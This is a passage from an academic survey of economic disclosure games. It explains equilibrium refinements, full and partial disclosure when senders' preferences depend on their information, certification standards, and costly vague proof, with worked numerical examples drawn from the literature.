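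Their test, coalition-proofness, makes this precise. For each payoff w, only the types of sender who currently get less than w matter, since no one else would want to join a deviation that gives w. Some of these types form a coalition if they can use messages that none of the other types below w can send, and if each message gives exactly w once the receiver correctly works out who sends it. An equilibrium passes if no such coalition exists for any w. Unlike the test of Cianciaruso and Bertomeu, this one allows a coalition to use several messages, including ones that senders already use. In the election, only the equilibrium with silence passes.

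The test can also favor disclosure. In another of their examples, a product has high or low quality and also a second feature, A or B. The buyer's response rises with the probability of high quality and falls as she becomes surer of the second feature. Sellers earn the most on average, about 0.71 each, in an equilibrium where nobody reveals anything. But high-quality sellers can upset it by proving only their quality, which earns them 1 and leaves low-quality sellers with 0. In the equilibrium that passes the test, the buyer learns the quality but not the feature, so the usual unraveling takes place wherever sellers agree on which belief is better.

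When the buyer wants a quality of at least 0.6, the test rules out none of the equilibria. Only sellers who now fail to sell would join a deviation, and in every equilibrium their qualities are below 0.6, so no group of them can average 0.6, whether the sale probability is 0.4 or 0.8. Sellers with better products could raise the average enough for some of them to sell, but those sellers already make a sale and would gain nothing by joining. Shishkin and colleagues likewise report that their whole class of pooling equilibria passes both the test from Cianciaruso and Bertomeu and a standard refinement by Cho and Kreps.

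Gieczewski and Titova do find support for receiver-friendly outcomes in a class of games that Hart, Kremer and Perry introduced, where the sender can reveal all his evidence or imitate someone with less. In these games, the payoff from mixing two groups of senders always falls within the range of the payoffs the groups would get separately. A payoff that rises with expected quality has this property. Hart and colleagues select equilibria by giving the sender a vanishingly small reward for telling the whole truth, and under their assumptions this produces the outcome the receiver would choose if she could commit to her responses. Gieczewski and Titova prove that every equilibrium selected this way is also coalition-proof, so senders acting in their own interest have no credible way to upset it.

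In other games, the test may reject every equilibrium. Gieczewski and Titova give an example with three types, in which type 1 can send message a or b, type 2 can send only a, and type 3 can send only b. In the only equilibrium, types 1 and 3 send b and get 0.4, while type 2 gets 0. The test rejects this equilibrium because types 1 and 2 could both get 0.5 by sending a. But if type 1 moved to a, type 3 would be alone on b and get 0.9, so type 1 would want to go back to b.

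The test also assumes that the sender's payoff doesn't depend on what he knows, so it doesn't cover the buyer who faces a monopolist. For that case, Ali and colleagues use the tiny reward for telling the whole truth, which eliminates the equilibrium in which nobody discloses and the price is 1/2. A buyer with a value of 0.3 gets nothing in that equilibrium, so even a tiny reward makes her prove her value, and the seller then sells to her at 0.3. All buyers buy in every surviving equilibrium, so trade is efficient. Glode et al. (2018) similarly find that, with voluntary disclosure between two trading parties, all equilibria that satisfy two standard refinements involve partial disclosure and efficient trade. In the pricing example, however, the surviving equilibria still allow almost any division of the gains, with the buyer's average share anywhere from 0 to nearly 0.25.

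## When the sender's wishes depend on what the sender knows

In 1988 Warren Buffett told Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders that he wanted the share price to stay close to what the business was worth, rather than as high as possible. Overvaluation bothered him as much as undervaluation. Hummel and colleagues quote him to show that some managers do not fit the usual model of disclosure. Such a manager wants a high estimate when his signal is high and a low one when it is low. The averaging proofs for full and threshold disclosure don't cover this case, because they assume that every sender prefers a higher belief.

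### Ideal actions

Suppose the receiver chooses an action, such as a share price, and her ideal action equals the signal s. The sender has his own ideal action, which may depend on s, and he loses more the further her choice is from it in either direction. Mathis (2008), in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, analyzes the case where the sender's ideal action is a linear function of s, α + βs.

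If the signal s is 0.3 and the sender's ideal action is 0.4, he likes 0.5 as much as 0.3 and everything in between better. In general, he prefers an action to exact disclosure if it lies between s and the mirror point 2(α + βs) − s, which is the same distance from his ideal on the other side.

The worst type for a message is a sender who could have sent it and whom no other possible sender wants to be mistaken for. For a seller who always wants a higher belief, this is the lowest signal in the message. Other senders have other worst types, as these four examples with signals between 0 and 1 show:

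| Sender | Ideal action | Worst type for "between 0.3 and 0.6" |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | s + 0.1 | 0.3, the lowest signal |
| Exaggerator | 2s − 0.5 | 0.5, where both sides want the same action |
| Smoother | 0.3 + 0.4s | 0.3, the signal furthest from 0.5 |
| Contrarian | 1 − s | none |

Mathis's example of an exaggerator is a surgeon who reports on a patient's condition before the patient decides how much surgery to allow. Both want more surgery when the condition is worse, but the surgeon wants less than the patient in mild cases and more in severe ones. The surgeon would therefore like the patient to think the case is more extreme than it is, and the patient deters vague reports by assuming it is in the middle.

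### Why a worst type is enough, and what it leaves open

If every message has a worst type, full disclosure is an equilibrium. Suppose every sender discloses exactly, and the receiver attributes any vague message to its worst type, which generalizes the skeptical posture. A sender who switches to a vague message gains nothing, because the receiver takes him for a type he doesn't want to be mistaken for.

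The argument shows only that the receiver can deter vague messages if she expects none, but she may expect some. Suppose signals are uniform, everyone knows that the smoother has one, and the receiver expects all smoothers with signals from 0.3 to 0.7 to say "between 0.3 and 0.7". She then chooses 0.5. A smoother with signal 0.3 has an ideal action of 0.42, so he prefers 0.5 to 0.3. One with signal 0.7 has an ideal action of 0.58, so he prefers 0.5 to 0.7. Nobody in the group wants to prove his signal, and the pool is an equilibrium, as is full disclosure.

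If sellers always want a higher belief, a pool breaks up because its best members would do better by disclosing than by being treated as average. Here, senders with low signals want a higher action and those with high signals want a lower one, so both prefer the average action to the one they would get by disclosing.

### Three conditions for full disclosure

*Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages* (Seidmann and Winter, 1997) extended Milgrom's theorem to senders whose ideal action varies with what they know. In Mathis's summary of the conditions, the sender's and receiver's ideal actions must both rise with the signal. The sender's ideal must also always be above the receiver's, always be below it, or cross it from below, as the surgeon's does. Full disclosure is then the only equilibrium outcome.

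The optimist and the exaggerator meet these conditions. The optimist with the highest signal in any pool gets an action below his signal but wants one above it, so he proves his signal. In a pool of exaggerators, the one with the lowest signal leaves if that signal is below 0.5, because he wants an action even lower than his signal. If no signal in the pool is below 0.5, the one with the highest signal leaves. The smoother's ideal action crosses the receiver's in the other direction, so he can pool.

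Giovannoni and Seidmann's *Secrecy, Two-Sided Bias and the Value of Evidence* (2007) considers a sender who can prove any true statement about his signal. Mathis reports their result that full disclosure is an equilibrium exactly when no two types would each strictly prefer to be mistaken for the other. This condition fails for the contrarian, who wants to be taken for 0.6 when his signal is 0.3 and for 0.3 when it is 0.6.

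Hagenbach and Perez-Richet (2018), in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, give a commercial example. A phone company has privately decided whether to enter the tablet market. If it is entering, it wants its rival to think it is staying out, so that the rival won't develop a new tablet. If it is staying out, it wants the rival to think it is entering and waste money defending the market. Whatever the rival infers from silence, the company gains from silence in at least one of the two cases, so always revealing its decision can't be an equilibrium.

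With straight-line ideals and equal dislike of errors in both directions, two types can envy each other only if the sender's ideal falls as the signal rises. The smoother passes, because his ideal rises, though slowly. (Mathis sets the limit at β = −1 and not at 0. But if the ideal is 1 − 0.5s, senders with signals 0.5 and 0.8 have ideals of 0.75 and 0.6, and each would rather be taken for the other.)

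Checking pairs isn't always enough. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, draw an arrow from each type to every type he would like to be mistaken for, which they call masquerading. Every set of types has a worst type exactly when the arrows never form a cycle. With finitely many types the reason is simple:

1. If a set has no worst type, every member has an arrow pointing at him from another member. Following the arrows backwards must eventually lead to a type already visited, which completes a cycle.

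2. If there is a cycle, the types in it form a set without a worst type, because each of them has an arrow pointing at him.

Suppose a sender holds two cards, each yellow or blue, and the receiver wins a prize for naming the combination. A sender with two yellow cards wants her to think he has one of each, a sender with one of each wants her to think both are blue, and a sender with two blue cards wants her to think both are yellow. No two types want to be mistaken for each other, but each type is one that some other type wants to be mistaken for. Silence therefore has no worst type for the receiver to assume, and whatever she guesses when the sender says nothing, some type would rather stay silent than show his cards.

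Hagenbach and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check in larger problems. If a type gains by posing as a higher type instead of a lower one, all types above him must gain from this too. They use this condition to show that a debate before a vote can reveal all the evidence under any voting rule short of unanimity, if a change in the evidence shifts everyone's preference between the two options in the same direction. Unanimity is easier because each voter then has an incentive to masquerade in only one direction.

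### How richer messages can destroy full disclosure

In a footnote, Kartik and colleagues claim that when all senders want the same thing, the old outcome survives and no new one appears. The smoother's pool contradicts the second claim, and a different card game from Hagenbach and Perez-Richet shows how the first can fail.

A sender with two yellow cards now wants the receiver to think that both are blue, one with two blue cards wants her to think that both are yellow, and one with mixed cards wants her to know it. If the sender can only show both cards or stay silent, full disclosure is an equilibrium, because the receiver takes silence to mean mixed cards and neither of the other types wants to be mistaken for that. If he can also prove that his cards match without showing their color, full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium. The receiver can't take this message to mean mixed cards.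 If she guesses yellow, a sender with blue cards gains by sending it, and if she guesses blue, a sender with yellow cards does.

### Signals without a limit

A message can also lack a worst type because the signals have no limit. Hummel and colleagues prove that full disclosure is never an equilibrium if signals have no upper limit and the sender wants a lower action than the receiver does when signals are high enough. The same is true if signals have no lower limit and the sender wants a higher action than the receiver does when signals are low enough.

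The reasoning is the same as for Milgrom's buyer when quality could be any positive number. In the second case, for example, whatever action the receiver takes after silence, senders with signals just below that action prefer it to the one they would get by revealing the truth, so they stay silent.

The signals need a limit only in the direction the sender wants to get away from. For a seller who wants the receiver to hold a high belief, quality needs no upper limit. An exaggerator requires neither limit, since the receiver can always answer silence with the action on which they agree. A smoother requires both, because he wants to get away from both extremes. Hummel and colleagues assume suitable limits in the rest of their paper.

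### The sender who certainly knows

Hummel and colleagues find the exact condition under which full disclosure is the only equilibrium when everyone knows the sender is informed. They call a signal an agreement point if the sender and receiver want the same action there. The sender is conservative at another signal if he prefers the action taken at an agreement point to the one the receiver would take if she knew his signal. Full disclosure is the only equilibrium if he is conservative at practically no signal. If he is conservative at a range of signals, there is also an equilibrium with pooling.

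When the sender's ideal action is a straight-line function of the signal and crosses the truth, the result depends on whether its slope, β, is above or below one half. The mirror point has slope 2β − 1. If β is below one half, this slope is negative, so the mirror point is always on the opposite side of the crossing from the signal. Every sender then prefers the crossing to the truth, and none wants to leave a pool that averages to it. If β is above one half, the mirror point is on the same side as the signal. Senders will then accept only actions on their own side of the crossing, so no pool can include senders from both sides. If β is also below 1, the sender closest to the crossing leaves any pool on one side, because he wants to move towards the crossing and the pool's average is further from it than his own signal. If β is above 1, the outermost sender leaves, as the surgeon did.

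When pooling is possible, the sender prefers it to full disclosure, because he could have proved his signal and chose not to. The receiver prefers full disclosure. Hummel and colleagues contrast this with Crawford and Sobel's classic cheap-talk model, where both sides, before the sender learns his signal, prefer the more informative equilibrium. So in the disclosure game, one can't argue that full disclosure will prevail on the grounds that both sides prefer it.

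### The sender who may know nothing

If the sender may have no signal, the receiver answers silence with the average signal among silent senders. A sender with a signal prefers silence to exact disclosure when this response lies between his signal and its mirror point. Which signals he hides again depends on whether the slope is above or below one half.

As with threshold disclosure, a sender whose slope is below one half and whose ideal never crosses the receiver's hides everything on one side of a cutoff. Suppose his ideal is always above the receiver's, and silence leads to the action η. For any signal below η, the mirror point is above η, so he prefers silence. For any signal above η, silence would lead to an action even further below his ideal than disclosure would, so he discloses. The cutoff is therefore η, as it is for a seller who always wants more, and it doesn't depend on the other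 details of the sender's wishes. With uniform signals and p = 3/4, the cutoff is 1/3 for every such sender whose ideal is always above the receiver's.

If the slope is above one half, he hides a band of signals and discloses both extremes. Suppose the sender is an optimist who wants an action b above the signal. He is silent when η lies between s and s + 2b, so he hides signals from η − 2b to η. With p = 3/4 and uniform signals, the averaging condition gives η = 1/2 − 6b² as long as the band doesn't reach zero:

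| How far above the signal he wants the action | Signals he hides | Action after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.46 to 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.385 to 0.485 | 0.485 |
| 0.10 | 0.24 to 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1/6 or more | 0 to 0.33 | 0.33 |

A mildly optimistic sender with a signal of 0.1 reveals it, because he doesn't want the receiver to believe it is as high as 0.44. A sender whose bias is at least 1/6 behaves exactly like a seller who wants the highest possible belief. Hummel and colleagues prove that when the sender's ideal line has a slope above one half, every equilibrium has this form and vague messages add nothing, but they also construct an example with a bent ideal line that has two such equilibria.

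The sender may reveal the signals on which the two sides disagree most and hide others. For example, if an ideologically polarized adviser wants twice the action that the policymaker wants, they agree when the signal is zero and disagree more the further it is from zero. When silence leads to a positive action η, the adviser hides only signals between η/3 and η, and reveals the extreme ones.

### The pooled band

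Proposition 10 of Hummel and colleagues covers the case where the slope is below one half and the ideals cross. If the sender can only disclose his signal exactly or stay silent, then in every equilibrium he discloses the signals in a single interval and hides the rest. With rich messages, there are also equilibria in which this interval contains a band around the agreement point, and for signals in the band he reveals only that the signal is in it.

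In an example from Hummel and colleagues, signals are uniform from −50 to 50, the sender has one with probability 1/2, and his ideal action is 9/20 of the signal plus 3/16. The sender and receiver want the same action when the signal is about 0.34. Hummel and colleagues report two equilibria in which the sender either discloses his signal exactly or stays silent. He discloses signals from −2.58 to 29.54 in one, and only those from −0.05 to 4.20 in the other.

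Both satisfy two conditions. At the lower end of the interval, the signal equals the average among silent senders, so proof and silence lead to the same action. At the upper end, silence leads to the mirror point. The mirror point of s is 0.375 − 0.1s, so when s is 29.54 it is −2.58, the average among silent senders.

They say that there are exactly two equilibria of this kind, but there are more. They take the lower end to be the one where proof and silence lead to the same action, and the upper end to be short of 50. Without these restrictions, three other intervals also work. With quadratic losses for both sides, the five compare as follows:

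| Signals the sender discloses | Action after silence | Receiver's average squared error | Sender's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 to 4.20 | −0.05 | 833 | 169 |
| −2.58 to 29.54 | −2.58 | 785 | 174 |
| −35.83 to 3.96 | 3.96 | 744 | 178 |
| −8.58 to 50 | −8.58 | 572 | 195 |
| −50 to 8.58 | 8.58 | 572 | 195 |

If the receiver learned nothing, her average squared error would be 833. In the first equilibrium she learns almost nothing, although an informed sender could prove everything and the two sides agree near the middle. Silence in this equilibrium may mean that the sender has very good news, very bad news or no news.

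The sender ranks the five in the opposite order. With linear ideals and squared errors, anything the receiver learns helps the sender on average if β is above one half and hurts him if it is below. Here β is 0.45, so each one-unit fall in the receiver's average squared error raises the sender's by 0.1.

None of these equilibria needs a vague message, and all survive in the rich message space, because the receiver can assume that an unexpected message comes from the sender whose signal, among those the message allows, is furthest from 0.34. The rich space also makes the bands possible. Take the equilibrium with disclosure from −2.58 to 29.54, and let every sender with a signal between −2 and 2.68 report only that the signal is in that range. These signals average 0.34, so the receiver chooses 0.34. A sender with signal 2 prefers this to disclosing the exact signal, because the sender's ideal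 action of 1.09 is closer to 0.34 than to 2. The same holds for signals in the band below 0.34. Senders outside the band can't truthfully send the message, and those who were silent remain silent, so the rest of the equilibrium is unchanged.

Any band centered on 0.34 works if it stays within the disclosure interval, so there is a family of such equilibria. A band helps the sender and hurts the receiver, but both effects are small here. The widest band, from −2.58 to 3.26, lowers the sender's average squared error by less than 0.01 and raises the receiver's by about 0.08. The proposition refutes a general claim that vague messages add no outcomes, but in this example the choice among the five intervals matters far more than the choice of band.

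### Which kind of sender are managers?

Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2018), in *A Model of Voluntary Managerial Disclosure*, use the theory to interpret companies' disclosures. Managers who want the highest possible share price should hide the worst news, while those who want a price slightly above the firm's value should hide moderately bad news and reveal the worst. Hummel and colleagues find the second pattern in earlier studies. Skinner (1994) found that firms volunteer extremely bad news more often than moderately bad news, and Kasznik and Lev (1995) found that firms facing larger disappointments were more likely to warn investors.

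They acknowledge that this is only suggestive, because none of these studies tests the prediction formally. Skinner himself emphasizes the risk that shareholders will sue after a sudden fall in the price, which gives even a manager who wants the highest possible price a reason to disclose very bad news. The threat of a takeover may also matter. In *Voluntary Disclosures, Corporate Control, and Investment*, Kumar, Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan (2012) study managers whose investment decisions are influenced by the market for corporate control. Those with a long-term stake in the firm disclose only extremely good and extremely bad news.

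About a quarter of managers' earnings forecasts are ranges, according to Kasznik and Lev. Researchers mostly assume that a manager who gives a range doesn't know the exact figure. Hummel and colleagues suggest that he may know it and choose a range to keep the price steady, as in the pooled band. But a band requires a slope below one half, and the evidence on bad news, as they read it, suggests a slope above one half, where their theorem rules out partial disclosure. Both accounts can't easily apply to the same managers, so ignorance remains the simpler explanation for most ranges.

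### A receiver who doesn't know which way the sender leans

So far the receiver has known the sender's ideal action for each signal. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet describe a researcher who advises a dean on whether to hire a theorist or an experimentalist. He knows which candidate is better, but he may have a hidden preference for one of them. If he favors the theorist and knows that the experimentalist is better, he wants to be taken for someone who favors the experimentalist and knows that the theorist is better. That second type also wants to be taken for the first, so the arrows form a cycle and full disclosure fails.

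Wolinsky (2003), in *Information Transmission When the Sender's Preferences Are Uncertain*, and Einhorn (2007), in *Voluntary Disclosure under Uncertainty about the Reporting Objective*, study receivers with this kind of doubt. Suppose everyone knows that the sender has a signal, uniform on [0,1]. With probability q he wants the receiver's belief to be as high as possible, and otherwise as low as possible. His signal tells her nothing about which he wants, and he can't prove it. If silence leads to the belief η, upward senders hide signals below η and downward senders hide those above it. The average of the hidden signals must equal η, which gives

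η / (1 − η) = √((1 − q)/q).

A small doubt about the sender's motive stops the unraveling, just as a small doubt about whether he has a signal does. If the two kinds of sender are equally likely, the receiver's belief after silence is 1/2 and half of all senders stay silent. If 90% are upward senders, the belief is 1/4. If 99% are, it is still 0.09, about the same as when the receiver knows that the sender wants a high belief but there is a 1% chance that he has no signal.

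Hummel and colleagues criticize Einhorn's model, among others, for letting the manager only disclose fully or say nothing. For a sender who wants either the highest or the lowest belief, this restriction turns out to be harmless:

1. Suppose a vague message leads to a belief above η. Downward senders won't use it, because silence is better for them. Upward senders will use it only if their signals are no higher than that belief, since they could otherwise prove them.

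2. As with threshold disclosure, averaging then implies that they all have the same signal, so the message reveals it. The same argument in reverse covers a message that leads to a belief below η.

3. A message that leads to exactly η works like silence. Every sender therefore gets what he would get in the simple game, and η solves the same equation.

The old outcome also remains an equilibrium. If η lies within the range of an unexpected message, the receiver can divide her belief between higher and lower signals so that it averages η, and no sender gains by sending that message. She assumes the lowest signal in a message that lies entirely above η and the highest signal in one that lies entirely below.

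Cheap talk adds nothing either. Suppose two phrases led to different beliefs. Among senders who show no evidence, all the upward senders would choose the phrase that led to the higher belief, and all the downward senders would choose the other. But upward senders who show no evidence are hiding low signals, and downward senders are hiding high ones, so the phrase the upward senders chose would lead to the lower belief, which is a contradiction. Uncertainty about motive therefore changes how much the receiver learns, but vague or unverifiable words still have no influence. They can matter only if some senders want the belief to end up somewhere in the middle, as the smoother does.

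## What can be proved, and what proof costs

In the earlier proofs, the sender could be as vague as he liked, but every informed sender could still prove his exact signal, no uninformed sender could prove his ignorance, and vague proof cost as much as exact proof. New messages can change these conditions. For example, a health inspector may issue only letter grades, an auditor may certify that a firm's files contain nothing more, and a manager who forecasts a range may give away less to competitors than one who forecasts a single figure.

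### Proving that there is nothing to show

In the uniform example with p = 3/4, the receiver's expectation after silence, η, is 1/3 because half of the silent senders have no signal. Suppose an uninformed sender can now obtain a certificate that he has none. A receiver who sees it expects the average signal, 1/2, so uninformed senders show it whenever η is below 1/2. The only silent senders are then hiding signals below η, and their average can't equal η unless η is 0. Nor can η be 1/2 or more, because uninformed senders have an expected signal of only 1/2 and the hidden signals would average less than η. So informed senders disclose everything, and the cutoff falls from 1/3 to 0.

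This is Milgrom's theorem with one extra file, a certificate worth 1/2. The certificate lets a sender with nothing to report prove that he has reported everything he knows, which Milgrom's buyer could already verify.

If only some uninformed senders can get the certificate, the others still give informed senders some cover:

| Share of uninformed senders who can prove it | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
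| Half | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.05 |
| All | 0 |

The certificate may also have a price. If the receiver expects uninformed senders to buy it, silence is worth 0, and they will pay up to 1/2. If she expects them not to buy it, silence is worth 1/3, and they will pay at most 1/6. At a price of 0.3, both outcomes are therefore equilibria. If uninformed senders buy the certificate, they end up with 0.2, less than the 1/3 they would get if it did not exist.

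Dye's uninformed sender knows nothing, but a real seller may know a little. Bertomeu, in *Truthful Communication Prior to a Sale*, a draft marked preliminary, studies sellers who know only a range that contains the value. Under his way of selecting equilibria, sellers never gain by proving the top of the range, so only the bottom, or floor, matters. Suppose the value is uniform on [0,1] and the seller can prove a floor that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and the value. The average value of sellers with floor x is (1 − x)/ln(1/x), which is 0.39 for a floor of 0.1 and 0.72 for a floor of 0.5. Because this average rises with the floor, each seller proves the highest floor he can, and the market unravels completely. The buyer doesn't know how much any seller knows, but almost every seller can prove a floor above 0.

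In Dye's model, by contrast, a seller with no information has a floor of 0 and is worth 1/2, while an informed seller whose signal is just above 0 is worth almost nothing. That gap stops the unraveling. Uncertainty about what the sender knows therefore stops it only if a sizable group can't separate itself from those with bad news. Shaofei Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, likewise attributes the failure of unraveling in several earlier models to uncertainty about how much evidence the sender has, combined with his inability to prove that he has no more.

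### Grades and pass marks

Each uniqueness proof began by noting that a sender with signal s can always get a belief of at least s by proving s exactly. The label "at least s" gives him the same guarantee, because nobody with a lower signal can use it. So if sellers can print "at least x" for every x but can never prove an exact quality, the averaging argument still works, and they still reveal everything. In general, when the sender always wants a higher belief, the argument needs each signal to have a message that nobody with a lower signal can send.

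*Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) gives sufficient conditions for complete revelation when players can make only certain certifiable statements. Harbaugh and To (2017) write in *False Modesty* that these conditions include a separate verifiable message for each type. Hagenbach and colleagues later identified a class of games in which a fully revealing equilibrium exists exactly when the available evidence meets a richness condition they define.

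Real certificates often can't prove exact quality. Suppose quality is uniform on [0,1] and the only certificate proves a quality of at least 0.4. If buyers expect every qualified seller to show it, they estimate quality at 0.7 with the certificate and 0.2 without it, so every qualified seller shows it. If buyers expect nobody to show it, they estimate a silent seller's quality at 0.5. A skeptical buyer who unexpectedly sees the certificate assumes the lowest qualifying quality, 0.4, so skepticism here keeps sellers from showing it. If exact proof were available, a seller with quality 0.9 would use it, and this equilibrium would fail.

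Without other information, the buyer has little reason for such suspicion. All qualified sellers would gain equally if she valued the certificate at its average of 0.7. They could jointly announce plans to use it, so Gieczewski and Titova's proposed test would reject the silent equilibrium.

Harbaugh and To give the buyer a reason to be skeptical of a seller who shows the certificate. In their example, she also has private information, which is favorable with probability q if the seller's quality is q. When nobody shows the certificate, she expects quality of 2/3 after favorable information and 1/3 after unfavorable information, so a seller with quality q expects 1/3 + q/3 from silence. That is 0.47 for a quality of 0.4 and 0.63 for a quality of 0.9. Either seller would get only 0.4 by showing the certificate to a skeptical buyer. The best sellers lose the most by showing it, so the buyer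 can reasonably suspect that a seller who does is one of the worst sellers who have it.

In this example, there is an equilibrium in which nobody shows the certificate as long as the standard is below 1/2. Harbaugh and To prove that private information, however weak, can have this effect if the standard is low enough or buyers already expect high enough quality.

In another version, the probability of favorable information is q³, which separates the best sellers more sharply from the rest. This version also has an equilibrium in which sellers with quality from 0.4 to 0.87 show the certificate, while better sellers rely on what buyers have already heard about them.

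One way to restore disclosure in the first version is to set the standard above 1/2. At 0.55, for example, sellers with quality from 0.55 to 0.65 do better with the certificate than with silence even if the buyer reads it as skeptically as possible, so they show it. The buyer then has to value the certificate at more than 0.55, so better sellers show it too, and Harbaugh and To find that in the only equilibrium every qualified seller shows it. Raising the standard from 0.4 to 0.55 can therefore raise the share of sellers who show a certificate from none to 45%. The other way is to add a second certificate at 0.6. Sellers who qualify for it always show it, so silence now means a quality of at most 0.6. A seller with quality 0.5 expects at most about 0.33 from silence and at least 0.4 from the lower certificate, so he shows the lower certificate. Adding the second certificate, which is also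 a vague message, therefore changes what buyers learn about every seller above 0.4.

Harbaugh and To compare their theory with data on how faculty with doctorates use their titles in 26 economics departments in one American state. In voicemail greetings, 5% of faculty at universities with doctoral programs used a title, against 27% elsewhere. On course syllabi, the figures were 1% and 41%. This pattern fits the idea that people with strong reputations avoid showing off, but local custom could also produce it.

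### Several pieces of evidence

In Milgrom's Proposition 7, a salesman has N test results, but the buyer can take in only k of them. The results are independent, given the product's quality, and a higher result is always better news. Milgrom proves that there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k best results. The buyer takes each reported result at the lowest value the report allows and assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. The salesman therefore gains nothing by reporting a result of 0.8 as "at least 0.8".

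For example, suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a test result of x would by itself lead the buyer to believe it is good with probability x. If she can take in only one result and the salesman shows her x, she infers that the other results were no higher, so each hidden test multiplies her odds that the product is good by x/(2 − x). If the result is 0.8 and there were two tests, her belief is 0.73. If there were ten, it is only 0.09, because a bad product is much more likely than a good one to score at most 0.8 on the other nine. With two tests, a result of 0.5, which by itself would leave her belief unchanged, lowers it to 0.25.

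The buyer in this example knows how many tests there were. In Hyun Song Shin's 1994 model, as Bertomeu describes it, the seller may not have received every piece of evidence. Each piece sets a lower or an upper limit on the value, and the seller can show it or hide it. He follows a "sanitization strategy", hiding everything unfavorable.

Suppose there are four tests, and each has a 70% chance of a pass if the product is good and a 30% chance if it is bad. The seller has each result with the same probability, independently of the others. He shows passes and hides failures, and the buyer sees two passes and two blanks:

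| Probability that the seller has each result | Effect of one blank on the buyer's odds | Her belief that the product is good |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | × 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 90% | × 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 100% | × 0.43 | 0.50 |

A seller gains by hiding failures when the buyer is unsure whether he has every result. If she is sure that he does, hiding them doesn't help him, because she treats an unreported result as badly as a failure.

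Rappoport gives a general condition under which beliefs about the sender's evidence make a receiver more skeptical. One receiver expects more evidence than another if, for every pair of sender types where one could pass for the other by withholding something, she thinks the type who could withhold is relatively more likely. Rappoport proves that if two receivers consider the same types possible, the one who expects more evidence responds less favorably to every type of sender, whatever the receivers' preferences. Conversely, a receiver who responds less favorably whatever the preferences must expect more evidence. The theorem applies to the equilibrium that is best for the receiver.

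A buyer who expects the seller to have more pieces of evidence on average is not necessarily more skeptical of silence. Suppose a seller has no evidence, one piece or two pieces with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, and that in equilibrium he hides a single piece but shows two. A third of silent sellers are then hiding something. If the probabilities change to 40%, 10% and 50%, sellers have more evidence on average, but only a fifth of the silent ones are hiding any, so the buyer is less skeptical of silence.

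Rappoport connects the theorem with the "CSI effect". A 2009 study by Shelton, Kim and Barak found that jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. A prosecutor would therefore prefer jurors who don't expect much forensic evidence to exist. Likewise, a strategic sender does better when the receiver thinks the sender is more likely to be someone who always reveals everything.

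### Would a tougher receiver learn more?

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) shows that, under natural conditions, a receiver who wants more information gains nothing by announcing in advance that she will treat silence very harshly.

The uniform example shows why. Suppose the receiver wants the reward to be close to the sender's value, so she pays s to a sender who proves s, and she commits to paying R for silence. She wants to minimize the average squared error. Raising R slightly helps the uninformed senders, whom she underpays if R is below 1/2, but it also overpays everyone who is hiding a signal below R. The two effects balance when

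pR² + 2(1 − p)R − (1 − p) = 0,

which is the equation for the disclosure cutoff. With p = 3/4, the best reward for silence is 1/3, the same as without commitment. If she paid 0 instead, every informed sender would disclose, but she would underpay each uninformed one by 1/2. Her average squared error would rise from 0.016 to 0.063.

Hart and colleagues select truth-leaning equilibria, in which a sender discloses everything whenever doing so is among his best choices, and the receiver takes an unexpected message at face value. A skeptical receiver does the opposite, but with a different kind of message. An unexpected message in Milgrom's game is a vague statement that several types could make, whereas each message in an evidence game corresponds to all the evidence that some type has. Taking such a message at face value therefore means believing that the sender has shown everything.

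Jiang applies this idea to a hedge fund that trades with its own money before it opens to outside investors. The investors don't know when trading started, so the manager can drop the earliest weeks from the record. Each week's return is high or low, and only the number of high returns minus the number of low ones affects beliefs. In equilibrium, some managers include early low returns even though starting the record later would make this difference larger.

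Many managers have more low returns than high ones wherever they start their record. If all of them showed nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that a manager with only slightly more low returns than high ones would prefer to show his own. These managers therefore show a variety of records, and investors respond to those that look worse than an empty record as if they were empty.

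### When vague proof is cheaper

Suppose again that the sender certainly has a signal, uniform on [0,1]. If exact proof costs 0.10 and is the only kind available, senders below 0.20 stay silent. If vague messages are also available and cost only 0.08, a sender with signal s can say "at least s". The receiver then expects a signal of at least s, so the sender keeps at least s − 0.08. By the averaging argument, everyone who proves anything keeps exactly s − 0.08, and nobody pays for exact proof. The cutoff satisfies t − 0.08 = t/2, so it falls from 0.20 to 0.16. The vague message reveals as much as exact proof and costs less, so more senders disclose and the receiver learns more.

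The result is different if only one vague message is cheap. Suppose exact proof costs 0.10, and the only other message besides silence is a certificate for signals of at least 0.5, which costs 0.02. The certificate saves a sender 0.08 compared with exact proof, so he uses it if the resulting belief is no more than 0.08 below his signal. Senders from 0.50 to 0.66 therefore form a new pool that uses the certificate, and the receiver believes 0.58. Those from 0.20 to 0.50 and above 0.66 prove their signals exactly, and those below 0.20 are silent. If the certificate's price rises to 0.10, the new pool disappears and everyone above 0.20 reveals his signal, so a higher cost leads to more disclosure.

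In textbook models, sellers with bad news are the ones who hide it, and sellers disclose less when disclosure costs more or when they are less likely to have information. These models impose at least two of three strong restrictions: disclosure has a fixed cost, a seller knows everything or nothing, and a seller must report all he knows or stay silent. Bertomeu shows that the predictions can fail when only one of these restrictions holds.

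In one of Bertomeu's examples, the seller may report any interval that contains the value, and narrower intervals cost more. Suppose the cost is 0.5 × (1 − √w), where w is the interval's width. Exact proof then costs 0.5, and reporting the interval from 0 to 1 is free. Bertomeu selects the equilibrium in which the sellers with the highest values get the best payoff that any shared report can give them. If everyone above x reports "at least x", buyers expect (1 + x)/2, and the payoff after costs is highest at x = 0.75. Buyers then expect 0.875, the report costs 0.25, and each of these sellers keeps 0.625. A seller with a value of 1 would keep only 0.5 by proving it exactly.

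Each seller below 0.75 reports his own value as the lower limit, so buyers learn it exactly. The best sellers are thus the vague ones. (Bertomeu prints an equation that would put the cutoff at 0 in this case. It equates the shared payoff with what the best seller gets from exact proof, whereas his method calls for the highest shared payoff.)

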